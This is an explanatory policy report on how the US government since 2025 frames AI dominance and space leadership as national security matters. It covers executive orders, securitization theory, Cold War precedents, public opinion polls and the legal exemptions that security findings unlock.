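# Treating AI Dominance and Space Leadership as National Security Matters in US Policy

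## What US policy means by AI dominance and space leadership

"AI dominance" and "space leadership" are stated aims of United States policy. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has treated each as a condition of national security, reasoning that a country that falls behind a rival in artificial intelligence (AI), or in reaching and using space, weakens its defences as well as its economy. A national security framing like this presents a subject so that officials judge it first by how it affects the country's survival or defence. In both fields, the administration has concluded that the government should remove, waive or soften rules that slow American companies down.

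The framing is older than this administration. During Trump's first term, the White House published a strategy for emerging technologies, including AI and space, that called American "dominance in science and technology" vital to national security. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress set up, delivered its final report in March 2021 and treated AI as a contest with China. In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies, which also tied American leadership in AI to national security. The biggest change in 2025 was how heavily the White House emphasized regulation as the obstacle to that leadership.

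### Four words for being ahead

Officials use four words for being ahead, sometimes in the same paragraph, and mostly leave them undefined, so their meanings have to be inferred from how they are used. The first AI order of Trump's second term, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has "leadership" in its title and makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence".

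Leadership is a more modest term than dominance. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the United States had a "comfortable" lead over its closest competitors in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). As he uses the term, a country leads when it is ahead of its nearest rival by any margin. An analyst could check this roughly by comparing the best American and Chinese systems.

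Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in his foreword to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's list of recommended steps for federal agencies. According to the plan's introduction, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. So dominance means being so far ahead that other countries build on US technology and follow US standards. The closest thing to a test of dominance is having the largest ecosystem.

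This is a weak test of dominance because the White House did not settle whether to count companies, chips, investment, models or users. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for the world's most powerful AI systems, the lead in applying them, and allies who build on American technology. A country might achieve only some of these goals. For example, it might own the best model while most of the world's developers use a rival's cheaper ones, and the plan leaves unclear whether that country would be dominant.

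It is also unclear whether the United States already has dominance. Sustaining dominance implies having it, but the Action Plan opens with the country "in a race to achieve" it. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), describes a race "for supremacy". Six months later, his order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), refers to "our global AI dominance" as something the country already has. Neither order attaches a date, quantity or comparison to these terms. Without a defined endpoint, the goal can be cited indefinitely as a reason to lift rules.

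"Technical overmatch" is a military term for an advantage so large that the opponent cannot fight on even terms. It appears in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a national security presidential memorandum issued in June and numbered NSPM-11. Trump defined eleven terms in the memorandum, but not overmatch. From the context, it concerns what the armed forces and intelligence agencies hold rather than what American companies can build, because he linked it to putting the most advanced commercial models in the hands of security staff "without delay". A country could therefore lead in AI but lack overmatch if its forces were slow to adopt what its laboratories made. The Action Plan recommends regular intelligence assessments of how far American, competing and adversary security services have adopted AI tools, which would provide a rough gauge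 of overmatch.

"Superiority" belongs mainly to the space documents. In American military doctrine a force has superiority in a domain such as the air or space when it can operate there, at a given time and place, without prohibitive interference from an opponent. Trump used the word more loosely in Executive Order 14369, the White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), where superiority in space is "a measure of national vision and willpower". But he then set targets that anyone can check:

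- Americans back on the Moon by 2028, "to assert American leadership in space"
- prototypes of new missile defences by 2028
- at least $50 billion of additional investment in American space markets by 2028
- the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030
- a nuclear reactor for the lunar surface, ready for launch by 2030

In August 2026, Trump wrote in NSPM-17, the White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), that American launch ranges must be able to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. That is more than five times the 181 launches from American soil that Scientific American reported for 2025, although the 181 excludes reentries. Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Space Dominance*, a law firm's briefing, that the government expects up to 10,000 licensed launches in 2035.

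These targets measure American activity, but superiority depends on how the United States compares with its rivals. A Moon landing in 2029 would miss the target date but might still beat every rival, and a thousand launches a year would not show whether American satellites could survive an attack. Still, failure to meet the space orders would be visible to the public in a way that failure to meet the AI orders would not, because anyone can check whether Americans land on the Moon in 2028.

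### The August 2026 technology strategy

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) puts AI and space on the same list but sets a different standard for each. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the director of the White House science office to submit such a strategy after every National Security Strategy, the president's general statement of security aims. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, reports that the strategy was released on 18 August and that the last document with this title came from the Clinton administration in 1995.

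The strategy has four pillars: choosing where to compete, making critical systems resilient, speeding up innovation, and protecting research from theft. Under the first pillar, the White House named three priorities for the battlefield. It wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military and other security uses of AI, which it calls a "rapidly evolving area". The AI goal is much weaker than the unchallenged dominance sought in the Action Plan a year earlier. This may be partly because the strategy covers only national security, while the plan covers the whole economy. The White House did not explain the difference.

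An appendix lists 14 "critical and emerging technologies", including AI, space technologies, directed energy and biotechnology, and tells agencies to maintain American leadership in each. The White House listed as one subfield of AI "interpretability and control", meaning research into why a model behaves as it does and how to keep it within bounds. It also said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". Its answer to that uncertainty is to develop the technology first, because resilience "cannot mean halting technological progress" and, it argued, leading lowers the chance that a breakthrough catches the country by surprise.

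The White House told agencies to update or remove burdensome rules "while protecting safety and security", and to make fuller use of the waivers that existing law allows on national security grounds. A waiver is an agency's decision not to apply a legal requirement, made under a power granted by statute. In the strategy, the White House also accepted that rivals can gain by agreeing not to compete. It gave as examples the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, but none from AI.

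### What each kind of document can change

The effect of these policies depends on the kind of document that sets them out. A statute is a law that Congress passes. A court may strike it down, but otherwise only another statute can change it. An agency rule, which the agency writes under a power granted by statute, binds companies directly. The agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments before issuing a rule, and normally has to repeat those steps to repeal it.

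An executive order is a presidential instruction to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains that such orders are numbered, cite the authority behind them, and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but he cannot rewrite a statute that way or simply delete a rule. Trump's January 2025 AI order therefore told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind conflicting actions "consistent with applicable law", or to propose doing so. His order on state AI laws has to work even less directly, because a president cannot repeal a state's law. He told the Attorney General to sue states and told other agencies to consider withholding grants and issuing federal standards. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill, which would displace state laws with federal law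 on the same subject if Congress passed it.

A national security presidential memorandum (NSPM) works much like an executive order and has the same legal limits. It deals with security policy and may have secret parts. Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, for instance, but had NSPM-17 published in the Federal Register. Action plans and strategies have no legal force of their own. The president uses them to tell agencies what he wants done with the powers they already have.

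The September 2026 order renaming AI has limited legal effect. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The instruction covers only "non-statutory documents", and the new term keeps the old legal definition, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition comes from a January 2021 statute, which CounselStack reproduces. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, but the statute will not change unless Congress enacts the draft. The order also does not bind the states, and California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term.

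The table lists the main documents in order. One of them, Executive Order 14335 of August 2025, preceded the space superiority order and aimed to substantially increase commercial launches by 2030, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Trump Signs Commercial Space Competitiveness EO*.

| Date | Document | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Makes "global AI dominance" national policy and orders a review of actions under Biden's AI order |
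| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Recommends steps to speed up AI, build infrastructure and export American technology |
| 13 August 2025 | Executive Order 14335 | Seeks more commercial launches and faster licensing |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Directs federal action against state AI laws |
| 18 December 2025 | Executive Order 14369 | Sets dated goals for "superiority in space" |
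| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Strengthens cyber defences and sets up voluntary government access to frontier models |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11 | Speeds up military and intelligence use of AI; replaces NSM-25 |
| 18 August 2026 | National Security Science & Technology Strategy | Sets priorities for security-related research and lists 14 critical technologies |
| 20 August 2026 | NSPM-17 | Sets the target of 1,000 launches and reentries a year |
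| 29 September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" order | Renames AI in federal documents |

(A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time.)

### Who checks, and against what

Oversight means checks by someone other than the developer or operator: licences, tests, reviews, disclosure duties, and liability in court when something goes wrong. AI and space start with very different amounts of oversight.

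A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, to launch a rocket commercially from American soil. The FAA applies safety rules known as Part 450. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies that commercial satellites use. NASA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, run launch ranges and buy launches.

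AI has no counterpart to the FAA. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI in medical devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writes guidelines and evaluates models but does not license them. In Executive Order 14409, Trump said that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. States have also passed AI laws. In space, the call to clear away rules therefore applies to the existing licensing system for rocket launches, while in AI much of it applies to state laws and to federal rules that nobody has written yet.

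Those checks can serve both safety and security, which the phrase "national security" tends to conflate. Safety means protection against harm that a system causes by accident, by failure, or by acting against its operators' intentions, while security means protection against harm that an adversary causes on purpose.

AI safety and AI security failures can look the same but need different remedies. Suppose an army uses an AI model to identify vehicles in drone footage, and the model labels an ambulance a missile launcher. If it did so because nothing in its training resembled the scene, that is a safety failure, and the remedy is wider testing and a better understanding of the model. If an enemy tampered with the training data to cause this error, that is a security failure, and the remedy is tighter control over who can access its data. In the Action Plan, the White House acknowledged the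 safety problem, writing that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that the resulting unpredictability makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. In NSPM-11, it defined "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and elsewhere in the definitions it listed "technical malfunctions" separately from "adversarial attacks".

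In space launch, too, safety and security are separate jobs, and in NSPM-17 the White House gave them to different departments. The Secretary of Transportation is to evaluate safety criteria for a new reentry site on federal land, which concern the risk to people on the ground if a returning spacecraft breaks up or misses the site. The Secretaries of War and Homeland Security are to report on securing launch infrastructure on federal property. Guarding a launch site against sabotage does not protect people nearby from falling debris, or vice versa.

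## How a subject becomes a national security matter

A commercial rocket or an AI model becomes a national security matter when someone presents it as one and other people accept the claim. Scholars of international relations call this process securitization. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver developed the idea in the 1990s and set out its standard version with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

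### The steps of securitization

Securitization begins with a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a president or a general. The speaker names something that must survive, which Buzan and his co-authors call the referent object. Most often this is the state, but it can be an economy, a culture or the natural environment. The speaker then claims that a threat endangers its existence and that ordinary politics cannot deal with it in time. Buzan and his co-authors treat this claim as a speech act, meaning that making it is itself an action, as making a promise is.

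The claim is only a "securitizing move" until its audience accepts it. Acceptance allows the speaker to take exceptional measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, emergency spending or the suspension of legal limits. Buzan and his co-authors consider a subject securitized once the claim has enough support to make such a measure legitimate, even if the government never takes one.

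Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes becoming a security matter as the last of three stages. A subject starts outside politics, then becomes political when governments and the public argue over it under normal procedures. It becomes securitized when a speaker frames it as an urgent threat to survival and so takes it out of those procedures. This framing is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority, describes a point of no return and a way to avoid it, and names a threat that resembles things people already fear.

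American AI policy has most of these parts. On 21 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American win, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). That month, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the country's edge to China would be a "national security threat", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The speakers are elected leaders, the referent object is the United States and its position in the world, and the audience includes Congress, federal agencies, the courts and voters.

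US policy fits this account imperfectly. Much of the administration's case concerns benefits the country would miss, such as setting global standards, rather than threats to its survival. The exceptional measures are also unusual because many of them free private companies from limits, rather than the government itself as in the standard examples.

### Militarisation, industrial policy and risk regulation

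Militarization means giving the armed forces, or military methods, a larger role in an activity. It often accompanies securitization, but either can happen alone. An army that buys AI software to schedule truck repairs has militarized the technology slightly, without anyone claiming that the nation's survival depends on it.

Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries, usually to promote jobs or growth. A subsidy for a chip factory is ordinary industrial policy when its sponsors justify it by the jobs it will create. They are making a security claim when they say the country could not survive a war without the factory. New America, a Washington think tank, describes a mixture of the two called techno-nationalism. Techno-nationalists see competition with China as largely zero-sum, expect technology to decide it, and put the demands of that competition ahead of domestic considerations.

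Ordinary risk regulation treats a danger as one among many. A regulator estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, weighs it against the cost of prevention, and sets a limit that companies and the public can challenge. Under Part 450, for instance, the FAA caps expected public casualties at 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. The FAA thus accepts a small risk in return for the benefits of spaceflight. A speaker who makes a security claim rejects that kind of trade, on the grounds that survival comes before everything else.

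Governments can treat a threat as a security matter even when other harms kill far more people. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared about 150,000 road deaths a year in 56 countries with worldwide deaths from terrorism, which averaged 5,312 a year between 1994 and 2004. Governments made terrorism a top security priority but left road deaths to traffic law.

### Criticisms of the theory

Critics have concentrated on the audience. Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions in the theory and judges it often too vague. If a security claim is a speech act with its own force, it is unclear why an audience must also be persuaded, and Buzan and his co-authors say little about who that audience is. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* partly addresses this by separating a legal audience, whose role comes from the state's rules, from a political audience, which matters because the speaker or the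 audience itself considers it relevant. Congress is the legal audience for a bill to preempt state AI laws. An executive order has no comparable audience, since a president can sign one without persuading anyone.

McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that securitization theory is too narrow because it covers only what powerful people say when they describe a threat, and only the moment they say it. The Paris School, a rival group of scholars, studies how officials also make things into security matters through routine work. A civil servant who adds AI to a list of critical technologies, or writes a security clause into a contract, may change policy without a dramatic speech.

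Another complaint, made by a contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, is that the theory gives analysts no way to tell a real threat from an invented one. Defenders can answer that the theory is meant to explain how security claims work, and that true and false claims can work the same way. This is a fair answer, but it means that showing AI has been securitized does not show that the danger is exaggerated, and that analysts need separate evidence to judge whether the race with China is real.

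Many securitization scholars also consider the process harmful because it cuts debate short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that tying AI leadership to national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of survival. But cutting debate short is sometimes right. The political writer Anatol Lieven has argued that governments should treat climate change as a security threat because ordinary politics has responded too weakly. People who think AI itself is the danger could make the same argument.

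### The race frame and the hazard frame

People now make two different security claims about AI. In the race frame, the main danger is that a rival gets ahead, while in the hazard frame it is the technology itself, through accident, misuse or loss of control. Either frame can be used to argue that the survival of the United States is at stake and to justify exceptional measures.

The race frame and the hazard frame lead to opposite rules on testing and release. Suppose a company trains a model that finds software flaws faster than any human expert. Two officials may agree about the model's power but disagree about which danger is greater. The official who holds the race frame wants American cyber units to have the model before China builds its own, and counts each month of outside testing as a loss. The official who holds the hazard frame wants outsiders to test the model before anyone uses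 it widely, and thinks skipping those tests to save time is a gamble.

Some policymakers in Washington have also viewed AI as a hazard. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a bipartisan group of four senators who wanted the government to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how large its risks would be.

Some measures suit both frames. Guarding a model's files against theft protects the American lead and keeps a dangerous system away from terrorists. People can also combine the frames. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower AI development because of the hazards, but only to the extent that democracies keep their lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites.

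### Sputnik, the missile gap and the Atomic Energy Act

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957, using a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the country, telling reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, argued that it was a matter of national security in hearings that opened that November. Congress accepted much of his argument. In July 1958 it created NASA, a civilian agency, and left weapons and military operations in space to the Department of Defense. That September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and science teaching.

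Securitization after Sputnik therefore had a largely civilian result. It also did not lead to deregulation, even though space was framed as a race. The country had no commercial launch industry in 1958 and no licensing system to clear away, and Johnson and his allies blamed weak funding and poor organisation for the Soviet lead. The race frame gives policymakers a reason to remove obstacles to speed, but they still have to decide what those obstacles are, and in 2025 the White House identified regulation as one.

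The "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 was an alleged Soviet lead that did not exist. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By then, American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The usual figure today is four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by the end of 1961, so it was ahead.

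| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 estimate for 1960 | 100 missiles |
| August 1958 estimate for 1961 or 1962 | perhaps 500 missiles |
| September 1961 estimate | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Usual present-day figure for 1961 | 4 launchers |

The missile gap episode supports the claim that people can accept a security claim whether or not it is true. It also shows that evidence can discredit such a claim if the thing in dispute can be counted. Even so, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Policy did not return to where it would have been if nobody had believed in the gap, although planners had other reasons for building the missiles.

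The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed some of the tightest controls in American peacetime law on national security grounds. It transferred nuclear work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, which is used in bombs and reactor fuel. Information about making nuclear weapons became secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Private companies could not own reactors under licence until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

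The Act let the commission set rules to protect health and property, and it is often used as an example of the hazard frame. But many of its harshest provisions were meant to keep the bomb from rivals, which is a race aim. Congress chose control because it believed the American lead depended on a secret. The race frame therefore leads to deregulation only when private companies hold the technology and the speaker can persuade others that rules are slowing those companies down. It can produce strict control when staying ahead depends on denying something to others.

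### Polls on leadership and regulation

Most Americans say US leadership in AI matters when pollsters ask about that alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both asked directly.

Other pollsters have asked people to weigh AI rules against the speed of development or the US lead. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey of this kind, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a similar question. Two polls mentioned the risk of falling behind: a Change Research survey described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and a Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

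| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in AI? | 43% extremely or very; 22% not too or not at all |
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative adults | Keep safety and data rules even if slower, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules; 9% speed |
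| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide, published September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if slower? | 86% support; 9% oppose |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Politico poll, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |

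Support for AI rules appears weaker in polls that mention falling behind a rival. The race framing may explain this, but the polls also differ in date, sample and wording, so comparing them can't show whether it does. Sponsors also choose which options respondents compare. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters six forced-choice questions for *The AI Safety Majority*. On all six, more respondents chose the option with required safeguards. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, found that a plurality thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States.

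A better design lets people rate several priorities separately. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC did this with 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

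The race frame has more support among Republicans than Democrats. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans, counting people who lean towards the party, considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Yet in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people evidently accept that losing the lead would be bad, but not that looser rules are the remedy. Securitization theory treats accepting a threat and accepting its remedy as parts of one acceptance, but the polls suggest that an audience can accept the threat without accepting the remedy.

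Attitudes to space may follow a similar pattern. In a 2023 Pew survey, 69% of Americans said it was essential for the country to remain a world leader in space exploration, but only 12% said sending astronauts to the Moon should be a top priority for NASA. The survey had no questions about launch safety rules.

### Experiments on race and security wording

To learn whether the race frame changes minds, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different wordings. Few have done this for AI, and there is hardly any experimental evidence on whether race wording makes Americans want less AI regulation.

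The closest experiment dates from 2018 and concerns military spending and cooperation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults and published the results in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read a short news article with one of three messages:

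- a national security official's argument that the country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- a warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to catastrophic war
- the same warning, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people

The researchers then asked whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that risked worsening the race, and whether it should work with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The official's message had no detectable effect on either answer. Musk's warning lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, though this figure is hard to interpret because agreement scales have no natural zero. Hawking's version described the same danger but had no clear effect.

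This is weak evidence for any frame. Only one of six comparisons showed an effect, and who delivered the message may have mattered more than what it said. Everyone had also read about an arms race before the experiment began, so it could not measure how the race frame affects people who have not just read about one. Perhaps the most useful result is that answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many respondents saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it.

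Security wording seems to have moved opinion more in a 2015 American online experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that support was 61% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when they were described as being for attack and working no better. Because the wording changed both the purpose and the effectiveness of the weapons, the experiment cannot show how much of the 20-point difference came from the appeal to protection.

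*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an experiment in which researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users in China of AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made them more willing to give personal data to private companies, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance, Cheng (2026) found that signals of a technological threat to the nation made people like a foreign AI system less. These results support the idea that rivalry can weaken people's caution towards domestic companies, but they may not apply to American voters.

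How well a race argument does also depends on the alternatives offered. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested replies to the claim that building more data centres would create jobs and keep the country competitive with China. A reply that supported building them with protections for consumers and the environment scored a net +44, while a call to slow or stop construction scored +4. Both replies answered the same claim, so the 40-point gap measures the appeal of the replies, not the effect of mentioning China.

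The hazard frame has also been hard for people to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that focus group participants did not find catastrophic AI risk plausible until moderators described a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then brought up films such as *Terminator*, though the moderators' script had mentioned Hollywood. Focus groups are too small to give an effect size, but the result fits the theory's condition that a threat should resemble something people already recognise.

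In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found, against their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI more. One possible explanation is that they thought a dangerous technology should not be left to an enemy. In that case, seeing AI as a hazard would have led them to see it as a race. The survey measured only an association, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

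*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policies whose features varied at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority, whether AI was used in the workplace, in policing or in war. Their preference for international over national rules was stronger for military AI than for the other uses. One would expect the opposite if a military setting were enough to trigger the race frame, but the experiment did not tell respondents that a rival was ahead.

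### Policy texts and the response in Congress

Officials are also an audience for the race frame, and studies of policy documents might show whether they accept it, but most existing studies address other questions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) coded 44 American and Chinese documents for the risks they describe and the remedies they propose. It looked for subjects the two governments could discuss, so it reported only areas of high or moderate overlap and cannot show how often rivalry outranks safety.

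*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI bills and policies by topic. The Colorado AI Act, for example, scores 0.42 on its largest topic. These scores describe what a document is about, and one of the study's groupings puts 20 documents together under "Safety & Security." To test whether framing AI as a race leads to weaker rules, researchers would have to separate safety from security, record which texts name a foreign rival, and check whether those texts contain weaker rules. If so, they would still have to determine whether the wording caused the weaker rules or only justified them afterwards.

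Accounts from Washington suggest that appeals to a race with China work well on officials. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of New America calls it an "open secret" that people in the capital can push almost any proposal through by linking it to China. Companies also appeal to national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Amazon's advice to the White House that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve national security. These examples show that people with something to gain commonly use such arguments, but not how often the arguments persuade officials.

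The argument that the US must win an AI race failed in an important Senate vote in July 2025. Senator Ted Cruz had argued that regulation could cost the country its lead, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had other reasons to object to the moratorium, including states' rights and the protection of children, so the vote did not test the race argument alone. Trump pursued the same aim that December through an executive order, which did not need a vote in Congress.

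## Legal powers that a security claim opens

A national security claim is sometimes the legal basis for an action, because Congress has granted some powers that an official may use only after finding that security requires it. More often, the claim is the political reason for an action that rests on some other law. One can tell the two apart by asking whether the action would still be lawful without the claim. Trump's January 2025 AI order would be, since a president can tell agencies to review their own rules for almost any reason. But his exemptions of coal plants from air pollution standards depend on the claim, since the Clean Air Act allows such exemptions only in the interests of national security.

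Opponents' options in court depend on whether security is the legal basis for an action or only the political reason for it. If it is the legal basis, they can argue that the facts do not meet the test Congress set. If it is only the political reason, disproving it usually does not help their case, and they have to show that the agency broke the law it relied on instead.

| Power | What it allows | Who decides | Court review |
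|---|---|---|---|
| Military and foreign affairs exception, 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1) | Making a rule without public comment | The agency | Yes; courts have rejected some claims |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Exempting a facility from toxic air standards | The president | Disputed in current lawsuits |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Exempting a federal action from species protections | The Secretary of Defense, whose finding binds a committee | Untested before 2026 |
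| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Ordering power plants to run | The Secretary of Energy | Yes; a court struck down an order in 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first; paying for new capacity | The president or his delegates | Rare and deferential |
| Classification | Keeping government information secret | The president and officials he authorises | Yes, but deferential |
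| National security systems exemption | Using AI outside the civilian safeguards | The agency that runs the system | Very little |

### Making rules without public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency can skip the usual draft and comment period to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The exemption depends on the government function involved, not on how much the subject matters to security. A rule on how the army trains drone pilots would qualify, but a rule on how companies test commercial AI models probably would not, even if the army buys some of those models.

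The administration reads the exception broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Declares Immigration Regulations Exempt From Public Notice* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. On that reading, an agency could restrict foreign AI services or cross-border data transfers without asking for public comment. The determination would change little for export controls on AI chips, because Congress exempted them from this procedure in 2018.

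A determination like Rubio's does not bind the courts. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition et al v. Trump et al* (2020), a federal district court struck down an asylum rule because the government had skipped public comment and the foreign affairs exception did not excuse the omission. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have narrowed the exception, although many national security instruments remain classified, which makes them harder to challenge. Courts can also strike down a rule that falls within the exception if the agency acted arbitrarily.

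Agencies can also avoid public comment without making a security claim. They can skip it for "good cause" if they find that it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) also lists exceptions for grants, contracts and public property. The government can therefore change its terms for buying AI, or for leasing land for a data centre, without seeking comment or calling either a military function.

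### Exemptions from environmental law

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covers toxic pollutants such as mercury, lets the president exempt a facility from a standard for up to two years, and renew the exemption, if he determines that the technology to meet the standard is "not available" and that an exemption is in the country's national security interests. No president had used this power before 2025, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026). A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, wrote the article.

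Trump has since exempted more than 180 facilities from air quality rules, including 71 coal-fired power plants (about a third of the industry) and every coke oven plant in the country. Companies could apply by email, as Olalde (2026) reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*.

The government's case looks weakest on technology. In October 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that coke oven plants would have no significant immediate trouble meeting the new standards. Six weeks later, Trump determined that the technology to meet them was not available. The NRDC lawyer who points out this conflict advocates for one side, but both findings are on the public record. Judges may never weigh them, because the Justice Department argues that courts cannot review the president's determinations at all. If that argument succeeds, nobody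 could enforce the two conditions that Congress wrote into the law.

The Endangered Species Act gives the Secretary of Defense even more freedom. Federal agencies must normally consult wildlife officials before they approve anything that could harm a protected species. A committee of senior officials can grant exemptions, and it must grant one if the Secretary finds the exemption "necessary for reasons of national security". The Act sets no other condition, such as a lack of alternatives.

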